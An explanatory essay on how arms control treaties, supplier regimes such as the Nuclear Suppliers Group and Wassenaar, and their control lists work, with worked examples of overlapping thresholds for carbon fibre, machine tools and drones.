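# Coordinating arms control treaties, export control regimes and control lists for emerging technologies

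## The treaties, supplier groups and lists that govern dangerous technology

States limit the international spread of weapons, and of the technology that goes into them, mainly through arms control treaties, export control regimes and control lists. A treaty binds the states that join it. An export control regime is an informal group of supplier states that agree on common lists and guidelines for exports, which each member applies through its own law. A control list sets out the goods, software and technology that need an export licence, usually defining them by technical thresholds. Since 2004, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 has also required every state to have its own export controls.

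Much of the trade at issue is in dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A fermenter that grows vaccine cultures can also grow anthrax. Governments define the category slightly differently. China's official definition, which appears in Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026), covers services as well as goods and technologies, and includes anything that could add to a country's military potential. In July 2026 China used its dual-use rules to block exports of such items to 14 European Union entities, including the arms maker Rheinmetall, in response to EU sanctions on Chinese and Hong Kong firms. Each national government licenses its own exports and can use that power for purposes that no regime has agreed.

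Well-aimed export controls can expose a weapons programme, make it more expensive and slow it down, which gives other governments time for diplomacy, sanctions or interdiction. But people who work on these controls don't expect them to stop a determined buyer for good. In *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Brockmann (2019) argues that even a state with modest industry can eventually get missiles or nuclear weapons despite them.

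### Treaties: banning a purpose

The two treaties on chemical and biological weapons define what they ban by its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, farming or medicine, and keeps it in a type and amount that fits that use. This definition also covers newly invented poisons.

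The purpose of a shipment is hard to determine at a border. Thiodiglycol is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas, and a customs officer inspecting a drum of it can only read the label. Control lists avoid this problem by naming specific items, such as the chemical itself or a pump with a certain lining, and requiring a licence whatever the buyer intends. Officials can check a name or a measurement, but a list covers only items that someone has already thought to include.

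The chemical and biological weapons conventions differ considerably in how compliance is checked. The chemical convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose staff are still uncovering munitions that Syria's former government never declared. The biological convention has no such body, and its parties are still negotiating over compliance and verification. Both conventions also forbid their parties to help others acquire the banned weapons, and export controls help parties meet that obligation. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, notes that the chemical and biological suppliers' guidelines refer to the articles containing this ban and to those that protect peaceful trade and cooperation.

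The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, sets a more specific rule for nuclear exports. Article III.2 forbids parties to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing it, unless the material is subject to safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

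The treaty does not define that phrase. Between 1971 and 1974 fifteen supplier states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to settle what it meant. They produced the "trigger list", so called because the export of a listed item triggers safeguards. The NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) reprints the list's history. The Zangger Committee still exists, with 39 members including China and Russia, but its understandings have no status in international law. The binding treaty therefore relies on an informal list to define the phrase in practice. Whether the list covers an item can also depend on the item's intended use. In November 2025 the committee clarified that it controls heavy water and deuterium only when they are for use in a reactor.

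In *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, delivered on behalf of the chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, Tropepi (2026) said that Article III.2 does not cover technology, such as reactor design information, or dual-use equipment that could help make a bomb.

Two further treaties cover conventional weapons, but both are narrower in effect. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 sets standards that a state must apply before it authorises an arms export, and is meant to curb diversion to unauthorised users. It had 118 parties in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026), though SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* notes that key suppliers and recipients remain outside. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980 mainly governs conduct in war, and its protocols ban or restrict particular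 weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The suppliers' list for missiles has no global treaty of this kind to support it.

### The four regimes

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement share a basic design. None is based on a treaty, and members' commitments are political. Members decide by consensus, then each government writes what was agreed into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Members also keep lists, exchange information on suspicious buyers, publish guidance on enforcement and brief states outside the group.

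India's 1974 nuclear test led to the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group by showing that technology supplied for peaceful purposes could end up in a bomb. Seven suppliers began meeting in London the next year, and in 1978 the group published guidelines with its own trigger list. It then fell idle until the early 1990s, when investigators found that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had bought dual-use items not covered by the guidelines and used them to build items on the trigger list. In response, the group adopted a second set of guidelines and a dual-use list in 1992. It also began requiring non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities before they could receive new trigger-list exports.

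The Australia Group began in a similar way, after United Nations investigators found that precursor chemicals and equipment used for chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war had come from Western companies. In 1985, Australia brought 15 participants together to align their export controls. The group added biological weapons in 1991 and now keeps five lists: chemical precursors, chemical plant and equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Australia is the permanent chair and supplies the secretariat.

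The Group of Seven industrial states founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, and members later widened it to cover delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons. Under its central rule, members agree to refuse, in all but the most exceptional cases, to export any missile or drone that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members decide case by case whether to license exports of other systems that can reach 300 kilometres and of many listed components and materials.

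The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. It succeeded the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which the United States and its allies ran from 1950 to keep military and advanced industrial goods from the Soviet bloc. COCOM lost its purpose when the bloc ended. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the 17 members closed COCOM on 31 March 1994 without having agreed on a successor, but kept up their restrictions in the meantime. They agreed on one in December 1995, and it began operating in 1996.

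When COCOM ended, the Nuclear Suppliers Group took over its atomic energy list, Wassenaar took over its munitions list with small changes, and a narrower dual-use list replaced its industrial list. The aim changed more than the lists did. COCOM worked against the Soviet bloc, whereas Wassenaar's members, who include Russia, designate no adversary and undertake to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms anywhere. Adding an entry to the lists still requires consensus, and SIPRI reports that by 2025 a Russian veto was holding up several additions. NTI describes the veto over list revisions as a thing of the past, but this is true only in the limited sense that governments have discretion in how they apply the agreed restrictions.

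The table gives the present membership and places six important states, none of which belongs to all four regimes.

| Regime | Founded | Scope | Members in 2026 | In | Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology; nuclear-related dual-use items | 48 states | Russia, China, Brazil, South Africa | India, Israel |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons; related dual-use items | 42 states and the EU | India | Russia, China, Brazil, South Africa, Israel |
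| MTCR | 1987 | Missiles, drones and other uncrewed delivery systems; related dual-use items | 35 states | Russia, India, Brazil, South Africa | China, Israel |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms; related dual-use items | 42 states | Russia, India, South Africa | China, Brazil, Israel |

These totals are the same as in December 2019. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names all 42 of its members, and the chair's statement from the 2026 Paris plenary (Australia Group, 2026) confirms the Australia Group's total of 42 countries and the EU. The table uses the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own founding date, though some accounts date the group from India's 1974 nuclear test.

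India is the only one of the six states whose position has changed much in the past decade. It joined the MTCR in 2016, Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. It remains outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, although members agreed in 2008 to permit nuclear trade with its safeguarded civilian facilities. Among other factors, members consider whether an applicant belongs to the NPT or an equivalent treaty, and India has never signed the NPT. It was still gathering support for membership in June 2026, as India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reports. Israel belongs to none of the four regimes, though NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* counts it among the states that follow the missile guidelines informally. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2019 Brockmann counted thirty states in all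 four, most of them Western and industrialised. The uneven membership of other states makes communication between the regimes awkward.

### Resolution 1540: a duty without a list

In 2003 the seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya exposed the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had supplied enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and others. Khan's sales, together with the fear of terrorism after September 2001, pushed the Security Council to address the gaps between existing agreements. In April 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding on every member state, regardless of which treaties that state has signed or which regimes it belongs to.

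*Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, a chapter of an online course, quotes the main duty, which is to "take and enforce effective measures to establish domestic controls" against the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, including "appropriate controls over related materials". Each government has to judge for itself what is effective and appropriate. The duty does not cover conventional arms, so it gives no binding support to most of what Wassenaar covers.

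The resolution does not include a control list. A small state with no missile engineers or virologists on its staff needs one to work from, and it can use those the regimes publish. Many governments outside the Australia Group use its lists, and a state can go further by formally declaring that it adheres to the guidelines. Albania and Montenegro did so in 2025, the first states to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015. Adherence does not give a state a vote. The Nuclear Suppliers Group acknowledges that outsiders have complained about requirements set without their participation, and replies that its members are only carrying out their own duties as suppliers.

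### From a proposal to a licence

In 2025 the Nuclear Suppliers Group amended entry 4.A.3 of its dual-use list, which covers turboexpanders, machines that chill a gas by letting it expand through a turbine. Industry uses them to liquefy gases, but they can also be used in plants that make heavy water for reactors. According to a briefing to NPT delegates (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026), members lowered the entry's range of outlet temperatures to match those at which the machines operate, and added helium to the entry. Outlet temperature is a control parameter, a measured property with a threshold that determines whether an item falls under a list entry.

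Such a change starts when one or more governments submit a formal proposal and a justification. The tests vary by regime. The nuclear group's dual-use list is for items that are "significant" and "controllable". In Wassenaar, a proposal is weakened if non-member countries already sell the item, and this test becomes harder to pass as Chinese industry improves. The nuclear group has no such formal criterion.

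Specialists then argue over the wording. The nuclear group's Consultative Group, which meets between the annual plenaries, can refer technical questions to a standing Technical Experts Group, such as whether a threshold is obsolete or a new technology needs an entry. Recommendations go back to the Consultative Group and then to the plenary, where all 48 governments have to agree. According to Brockmann, a list change usually takes two to four years, or less if members share a sense of urgency. The Australia Group can adopt some changes more quickly between meetings if no participant objects to the text by a set date. Changes can also remove items. In 2025 Wassenaar members took certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and lighting systems off their list because these no longer had any military significance.

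At this point the new text does not bind any company. The nuclear group posts agreed changes on its website after each plenary, but sends them to the IAEA for official publication only every three years. The IAEA published the decisions of 2023, 2024 and 2025 on 21 April 2026. Each government chooses whether to act on the website notice or the IAEA publication. A change agreed in 2023 could therefore be law in one member state but missing from another's list until 2026, without either government breaking the rules.

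In the European Union, the text goes into Annex I of the Dual-Use Regulation, which combines the control lists of all the regimes. The Commission announced its latest update on 14 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), the update added decisions that Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had made in 2025, and the Council and the European Parliament then had two months to scrutinise it. The 2025 decisions could therefore reach European exporters in mid-November 2026 at the earliest. Including the years of negotiation, three to five years can pass between a government's first proposal and a rule that companies must obey. Britain, now outside the EU, amends its lists by separate regulations. Ministers laid the latest before Parliament on 3 November 2026, to take effect on 1 December,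 according to an official notice reprinted in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

The entry is first applied to a sale when a manufacturer receives a foreign order for a turboexpander and compares the machine's specifications with those in the entry. If they match, the manufacturer applies to its national authority for a licence, and officials consider the buyer, the stated use and the risk that the machine will end up elsewhere. The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do not decide on the application collectively. If the authority refuses, it sends the other members a denial notification, and they undertake not to approve the same sale without consulting it first. Refusals are rare by the group's own account, and nearly all have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

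### Items below the threshold and exports without a parcel

Members keep their thresholds narrow so that ordinary trade can go on without a licence. A careful buyer may therefore try to avoid the controls by ordering a machine that performs just below the listed threshold, or one too new to be on any list.

Catch-all controls address the gaps in control lists by requiring a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows or is told of a dangerous end use. In effect, they add the treaties' test of purpose to a system based on lists. The authorities may have intelligence about a customer and tell the exporter that a particular order needs a licence. Or the exporter may learn something that points to a weapons programme, in which case it must report what it knows, and the authorities decide whether to require a licence. All four regimes have adopted the idea, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group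 wrote it into its guidelines in 2004.

The catch-all also depends on somebody knowing what the goods will be used for. A government with a small intelligence service can tell its exporters little about this, and exporters who don't question their customers will have little to report. *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls* adds that firms and officials find it hard to tell when the catch-all should apply to emerging technologies, so countries that have adopted the same guideline come to apply it differently.

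The other difficulty is that exports are not always physical goods. Intangible technology transfer is the export of controlled knowledge or software electronically or in person. For example, an engineer might email drawings of a controlled turboexpander to a customer abroad, or a specialist might travel there to explain how to build it. If the technology is on the control list, the licence requirement is the same as for the machine. Enforcement is harder, however, because no goods pass through customs and the authorities may have only the company's own records as evidence.

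The regimes have long discussed technology transfers that never take physical form. Brockmann reviewed the public statements from their annual plenaries and found the subject on the agendas of the Australia Group, the MTCR and Wassenaar in 2015, 2016 and 2017, with delegates often repeating the same national presentation in each regime. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a good practice document on these transfers for its members, and the Australia Group discussed them again in June 2026. In the 2025 study, Brockmann suggests that the Australia Group should be more open about the limits of lists and explain how governments can use catch-all and other non-list controls on such transfers.

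## Overlap, conflict and gap between control lists

Catch-all controls deal with goods that no list describes. A different problem arises when several lists describe the same goods. A carbon fibre product may appear on three of the four regimes' lists. A lathe may need a licence under one list but not under another, because officials chose different measurements for the two entries.

An overlap is an item that two regimes cover. A conflict is an item they treat incompatibly, and a gap is an item of concern that no regime covers.

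Overlap is often harmless. Suppose one list covers pumps that move more than 10 litres a minute, and another covers the same pumps above 20. An exporter can measure the flow once and know whether the pump is controlled under each list, so the different thresholds do not conflict. Lists conflict when one assessment cannot settle a product's status under both, which can happen because they define controlled items by different properties or because their rules lead a licensing officer to opposite decisions. Gaps are harder to identify because they depend on what governments consider to be of concern. Two governments can agree on what the lists cover and still disagree about whether anything is missing. In 2019, for example, no regime had a separate entry for 3D printers, and members' views differed on whether one was needed.

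Harmonization removes a conflict by making the rules the same or compatible. The two pump lists would use the same measure, or measures that convert into each other. Coordination is less demanding because the regimes inform or consult each other but keep their own rules. Merger would replace the separate regimes with one that has a single membership, list and decision-making procedure. Before the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar could merge, their members would have to decide whether China, which belongs only to the nuclear group, should join the discussion of conventional arms or leave the discussion of nuclear exports.

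States were trying to harmonize lists long before any of the regimes existed. *Revising export control lists* (Evans 2014) traces the effort back to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who sorted goods into those useful only in war, only in peace, or in both. In 1909 the Declaration of London turned this scheme into three agreed lists of what a navy could and could not seize. But the declaration let each state move goods to a stricter list on its own. During the First World War states moved so many that nearly all trade became contraband, and the agreed lists did little good.

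### Regimes with nobody in charge

Political scientists call a set of institutions like the export control regimes a regime complex, which Raustiala and Victor (2004) define as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* studies the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and genetic codes. For most of history nobody owned these, but during the twentieth century they became the property of states and firms. The rules developed in five separate institutions: a convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a network of crop research centres, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property and the biodiversity convention.

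A regime complex is nonhierarchical. Within a country, a court or parliament can decide which of two conflicting rules prevails. Alter and Raustiala (2018) argue in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* that international institutions have no agreed way to do this, and that much of the politics of a regime complex follows from that. If the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar write incompatible entries for the same machine, nobody has the authority to remove either one.

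The supplier groups behave fairly closely to how Raustiala and Victor expected regime complexes to behave. Old arrangements shape new ones, as when Wassenaar started from COCOM's lists. States look for the forum that suits them best, and in export control they can do this by staying out of a regime. Brockmann notes that several supplier states have chosen to remain outside particular regimes, partly to avoid having their sales restricted or criticised. Inconsistencies collect at the "joints" between regimes because different negotiators work on different timetables. States often deal with those inconsistencies later, when they put the rules into practice, because reopening the negotiations would take too much effort.

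Thirty states belong to all four regimes, but their shared membership may not prevent inconsistencies between the control lists. Alter and Raustiala argue that two institutions with identical members can still reach different decisions if their mandates and staff differ. Large governments send separate specialists to each regime, so the same country's nuclear experts and conventional arms experts may each help to write an entry without knowing much about the other's.

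Scholars also see advantages in overlap. Alter and Raustiala cite work by Gehring and Faude, who found that competition between overlapping institutions can lead to turf battles but can also settle into a division of labour. Keohane and Victor make a stronger case in a paper on climate change summarised by Harvard's Belfer Center. They argue that when governments can't agree on a single scheme, a loose set of regimes may be more flexible and adaptable than the realistic alternatives. Their conditions include coherence, accountability and determinacy, meaning that the rules make clear what they require, and they judged that the climate arrangements did not meet their criteria.

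Overlap between export control regimes allows one to fill gaps left by another. Because China is outside Wassenaar, its regime commitment to control machine tools comes from the nuclear list. If a dispute blocks an update in one regime, a related entry in another may still cover the goods. Determinacy is the condition most at risk from overlap, because an exporter facing several entries has to work out which apply.

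### How far the lists overlap

Brockmann published a count of overlaps by technology area, drawn from a briefing that a government's senior technical adviser gave in September 2019.

| Regimes with at least one entry in the area | Technology areas |
|---|---|
| Four | Advanced manufacturing; chemical precursors |
| Three | Advanced materials; energetic chemicals, such as explosives and propellants; electronics; uncrewed aerial vehicles |
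| Two | Lasers; navigation and guidance; rockets and ballistic missiles; subtractive manufacturing, meaning machines that cut material away |

All ten areas appear on at least two lists. This overstates the overlap, because a single entry is enough for a regime to count as covering an area. Two regimes can both list electronics without listing any of the same components. Only comparing individual entries shows whether two regimes control the same items, and what happens where they do.

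### Carbon fibre: one material, three reasons

Carbon fibre is very strong and stiff for its weight, so manufacturers use it in aircraft, wind turbine blades and bicycle frames. The MTCR, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar all list high-performance fibres impregnated with resin, but for different reasons. The MTCR lists them because missile builders can wind them into casings for solid-fuel rocket motors, and Wassenaar because aircraft makers use them in the structure of fighter jets. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists them because they can form the rotor of a gas centrifuge, a cylinder that has to spin extremely fast without breaking apart to enrich uranium. Brockmann points out that the technical concern is much the same in all three cases, since the material makes light parts that withstand great stress.

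The regimes therefore measure the same two properties, both expressed in metres. Specific tensile strength is the fibre's strength divided by its weight per unit of volume, and specific modulus is its stiffness divided by the same figure. Specific tensile strength equals the greatest length of fibre that could hang without breaking under its own weight.

The nuclear, Wassenaar and missile entries in the EU's 2021 list set different thresholds for carbon fibre. The nuclear entry covered fibre with a specific modulus of at least 12.7 million metres or a specific tensile strength of at least 235,000 metres. The Wassenaar entry required both properties and set higher thresholds, at more than 14.65 million and more than 268,200 metres. The missile entry had much lower thresholds, 3.18 million and 76,200 metres, but applied only to fibre prepared with resin or metal for use in listed missile structures.

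A common industrial grade of fibre typically has a tensile strength of 4.9 gigapascals, a stiffness of 230 gigapascals and a density of 1.8 grams per cubic centimetre. A cubic metre of it weighs about 17,660 newtons. Dividing the strength by this weight gives roughly 277,000 metres, and dividing the stiffness by it gives about 13 million metres. The fibre meets both nuclear thresholds. It meets Wassenaar's threshold for strength but not for stiffness, so Wassenaar's entry does not cover it.

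The two lists set different thresholds for carbon fibre, but they do not conflict. Any carbon fibre that meets Wassenaar's thresholds also meets the nuclear group's, and the maker needs only one set of measurements to check a fibre against both. Governments have decided that a somewhat weaker fibre matters for centrifuges but not for fighter jets. Evans makes the general point that items are on a control list for different reasons, even when a country prints them all in one document.

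### Machine tools: two ways to measure precision

Machine tools such as lathes, milling machines and grinders cut or grind metal and other hard materials into shape. The most precise ones can make weapon components as well as turbine blades and medical implants, and both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar list them. Both relied mainly on accuracy to decide which machines to control until 2015, when Wassenaar changed its main control parameter to unidirectional positioning repeatability. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not make the same change.

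Accuracy measures how close the machine comes to the position its program commands. Repeatability measures how close together its positions are when it repeats the same command many times. A clock that is always five minutes fast has good repeatability and poor accuracy. "Unidirectional" means the test compares only movements that approach the target from the same side, so it leaves out the slack in the drive that appears when a machine reverses direction.

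Engineers can obtain both figures from the same kind of test. The International Organization for Standardization describes it in ISO's *Test code for machine tools* (2014): the tester sends an axis of the machine to a series of positions several times over and measures where it stops. Each position then has an average error, *m*, and a standard deviation, *s*, which describes how widely the attempts scatter. In simplified form, the two measures are:

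- Repeatability = the largest value of 4*s* along the axis.
- Accuracy = the largest value of (*m* + 3*s*) minus the smallest value of (*m* − 3*s*) along the axis.

The average error appears only in the accuracy formula. The nuclear group uses the 1988 edition of the test code, while Wassenaar uses the 2014 edition, which handles scatter differently. The accuracy formula above follows the 1988 edition, and the repeatability formula follows the 2014 edition.

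The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) cover a lathe that is accurate to better than 6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) along any linear axis and can machine parts more than 35 millimetres across. Wassenaar's entry for lathes, as it stood in the EU's 2021 list, applied at a repeatability of 0.9 micrometres or better on axes shorter than a metre, and 1.1 micrometres or better on longer ones. The table applies these thresholds to two hypothetical lathes with axes shorter than a metre. Each lathe is large enough for the nuclear entry, and each can cut a curve by moving two axes at once, which both entries require.

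| | Lathe A | Lathe B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error along the axis | From −3 to +4 µm | From −1 to +1 µm |
| Standard deviation at every position | 0.2 µm | 0.5 µm |
| Repeatability | 0.8 µm | 2.0 µm |
| Accuracy | 8.2 µm | 5.0 µm |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group entry (better than 6 µm accuracy) | Outside | Covered |
| Wassenaar entry (0.9 µm repeatability or better) | Covered | Outside |

In the carbon fibre example, one entry fell entirely within the other. Here each list covers a machine that the other misses, and no adjustment of the thresholds would make the two entries match. To keep Lathe B under control with a repeatability measure, the nuclear group would have to set its threshold at 2 micrometres or more, which would also bring in Lathe A and every other machine that is consistent but inaccurate.

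There is a good engineering argument for Wassenaar's choice. Lathe A's errors are large but steady, so a skilled buyer can measure them and program the controller to correct for them. Only the small scatter then remains, making Lathe A more precise than Lathe B could ever be. The nuclear group's test takes account of any compensation exported with the machine, but not of what the buyer might add later. However, accuracy describes what a machine can do on arrival, which matters if the buyer lacks the instruments or skill to improve it. Switching to Wassenaar's measure would also release some machines that nuclear suppliers now control, and governments could reasonably hesitate to do that.

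The conflict is narrower than the table might suggest, because the choice between accuracy and repeatability matters most for lathes and for simpler mills and grinders. The nuclear entry covers milling machines with an accuracy better than 6 micrometres and grinders better than 4. It also covers most mills and grinders that can coordinate five or more axes at once, whatever their accuracy. A five-axis mill can cut complicated curved shapes, and the nuclear group treats that ability as reason enough to require a licence.

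Technical experts from the two groups have met to discuss the problem. According to Brockmann, they considered possible solutions, but by 2019 the nuclear group's members had reached no consensus on adopting repeatability. They disagreed about certain aspects of its use for nuclear controls. Some delegates still thought the talks worthwhile because both sides gained a better technical understanding and a clearer idea of the options.

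The disagreement appears to have outlasted those talks by several years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's July 2023 list still used accuracy and the 1988 test, and the only 2025 list change that the group described in its May 2026 briefing concerned turboexpanders. However, the Wassenaar Arrangement reported after its December 2025 plenary that it had kept up informal technical contacts with the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the MTCR on control list issues.

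A lathe with an accuracy of 8 micrometres and a repeatability of 2 micrometres falls outside both entries. Whether that is a gap depends on who is buying it and why. Britain controls such machines for some purposes under a separate schedule, *Other arms- and WMD-related goods and technology*, which covers numerically controlled machine tools with an accuracy of 30 micrometres or better, "other than those specified in" the two existing entries. Raustiala and Victor expected negotiators to use similar wording, which they call a savings clause, to mark the boundary between regimes. British exporters therefore face both measures in the two main entries and a looser accuracy threshold in the schedule.

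### Drones: one aircraft, three tests

The MTCR began with missiles, and its founders treated drones as another kind of uncrewed vehicle that could deliver a weapon. Category I covers systems that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and members presume they will refuse to export them. Other complete systems with that range fall into Category II.

Operators can trade fuel for cargo, so a drone's advertised range and payload are not enough to determine its category. A drone advertised as carrying 400 kilograms for 2,000 kilometres might, with less fuel, carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and if so it belongs in Category I. Licensing officers have to consider what the aircraft could do as well as what the customer plans to do with it.

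The EU's 2021 version of Wassenaar's dual-use list covered drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for an hour or more, and those that can stay up for at least half an hour if they can also take off and fly steadily in strong gusts. It did not use range or payload as criteria for these drones. The Australia Group lists spraying and fogging equipment made for fitting to aircraft or drones, and its main criterion is whether the equipment produces droplets fine enough to spread a biological agent.

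A small surveying drone with 90 minutes of endurance, a range of 100 kilometres and a camera as its only payload is therefore on Wassenaar's list but not the MTCR's. If a farmer fits it with a sprayer, the Australia Group's entry may apply to the sprayer. These three tests seldom conflict, because each concerns a separate danger. The resulting rules can still differ for a large armed drone. The MTCR has a presumption of refusal, while Wassenaar, which lists military drones among its munitions, leaves the decision to each government. A state that belongs to both can comply with both by refusing the export, so on paper the stricter rule applies.

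The United States has moved away from the stricter rule. American manufacturers complained that they were losing customers to competitors in China and Israel because of it. Brockmann names these two countries, both outside the MTCR, as the other main exporters of military drones. The United States first sought fundamental changes to the regime's control parameters, which would have needed every member's consent. In July 2020 it acted alone, announcing that it would treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. It went further in September 2025, when it decided to review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, instead of treating them as missiles.

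The American position has some logic. A large surveillance drone that takes off from a runway, flies slowly and returns is more like a crewed aircraft, which the MTCR has never covered, than a ballistic missile. When the main competitors are outside the regime, refusing a sale may also just mean that one of them makes it instead. The objection is that the thresholds are based on how much a vehicle can carry and how far, and a drone that normally returns can also fly one way. The change also sets a precedent that other members, including Russia, India and Brazil, could use to reclassify systems they want to sell.

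Neither American decision changed the MTCR's list, so two members can apply the same entry to the same drone and start from opposite presumptions about whether to export it. Harmonizing the text of the lists would not remove this conflict between members of one regime.

### What a mismatch costs, and how one list absorbs it

With two measures, a lathe maker has to produce and defend two sets of figures. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's accuracy test, the machine and the measuring equipment must stay at the same ambient temperature for 12 hours before the test and throughout it, and the instruments must be at least four times as accurate as the machine is expected to be. A manufacturer can avoid testing every machine if its national authority accepts an average from five machines of the same model. If a lathe or mill falls just outside the threshold, with a stated accuracy between 6 and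 8 micrometres, its maker should confirm the figure every eighteen months.

Wassenaar's rules have a parallel procedure for repeatability. It also uses five machines and an eighteen-month check, but with a different margin and the newer edition of the test code. A maker whose model is borderline under both entries has to keep both records up to date. If the machine can mill as well as turn, the nuclear rules require a check against each entry that applies.

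Brockmann notes that the extra work falls on research institutes and licensing officials as well as companies. Officials have to know which entry applies because it affects what they should ask for. Before approving an item on the nuclear dual-use list, a government should obtain a statement from the buyer about how and where the item will be used, and an explicit assurance that it will not go into a nuclear explosive or an unsafeguarded part of the fuel cycle. If the destination country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should also secure a right of consent over any resale to a third country. These conditions do not apply to a lathe that needs a licence only under Wassenaar's entry. Some licensing authorities, according to Brockmann, have only one or two people to attend all the regime meetings, so they will not have a specialist for each list.

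Most governments combine the regimes' lists and require a licence if an item meets any of the entries. In the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025), the first digit after the letter in an entry's code normally shows which regime the entry came from: 0 for Wassenaar, 1 for the MTCR, 2 for the nuclear group and 3 for the Australia Group. Machine tools therefore appear under both 2B001 and 2B201, and the fibres under 1C010, 1C210 and 9C110. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) also has marks in the margin that identify, for example, items on Wassenaar's "sensitive" and "very sensitive" lists.

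Adding the regimes' coverage together solves the legal problem, since Lathe A and Lathe B both need a licence to leave the EU. As a result, European exporters are subject to the widest version of the controls and all the tests that go with it.

A single list also has to combine texts of different ages. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows that the edition published that November drew on an MTCR text from March 2024, a nuclear text from July 2024 and a Wassenaar text from December 2024. The missile controls were therefore twenty months old when they appeared. According to the University of Liège (2025), the same update covered some risks on which EU member states had agreed unanimously but the regimes had not.

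Delays can be much longer elsewhere. In 2014 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule implementing decisions that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had made in 2005, 2009, 2012 and 2013, nine years after the oldest of them. A later US rule, described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export regulations revised to reflect nuclear group changes*, implemented decisions from 2019 and 2022 together.

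Raustiala and Victor expected practical solutions like this to shape the formal rules eventually, as states adopted whatever had worked. For machine tools, a combined list may instead help keep the formal rules as they are, because it spares each government from deciding whether accuracy or repeatability is the better measure. Most of the burden falls on manufacturers and licensing staff, who have no vote in either regime. Governments therefore have little reason to reopen a technical argument they have already failed to settle once.

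## Keeping weapons treaties and supplier lists in step

Treaties have their own lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three schedules of chemicals, and the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and access than an ordinary safeguards agreement, has two technical annexes. Supplier groups list many of the same goods, but the consequences differ. Parties to the chemical convention must declare what they do with a scheduled chemical and accept inspections, while an exporter needs a licence for a chemical on the Australia Group's list. A supplier may ship an item on a nuclear trigger list only if safeguards will apply, and a state with an Additional Protocol must report the export to the IAEA if the item is in Annex II.

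Lists that serve different purposes don't have to match, but a mismatch is harmful when governments add a newly recognised danger to one list and don't update another that should reflect it. The Biological Weapons Convention avoids this problem only because it has no list for the Australia Group's lists of pathogens and toxins to match.

### Who can change a list

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party may propose a change to the schedules. The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 60 days to evaluate the proposal. The Executive Council, a smaller body of elected parties, must make its recommendation within 90 days. If it recommends adoption, the parties have another 90 days to object. If none does, the change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of the approval. An uncontested change can therefore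 take about a year.

A single objection sends the proposal to the next annual Conference of the States Parties. The Conference tries for consensus, but can decide by a two-thirds majority if that fails, so one state can delay a new entry but cannot veto it. Amending the main text of the convention is much harder, because no party may vote against the amendment and every party that voted for it must then ratify it.

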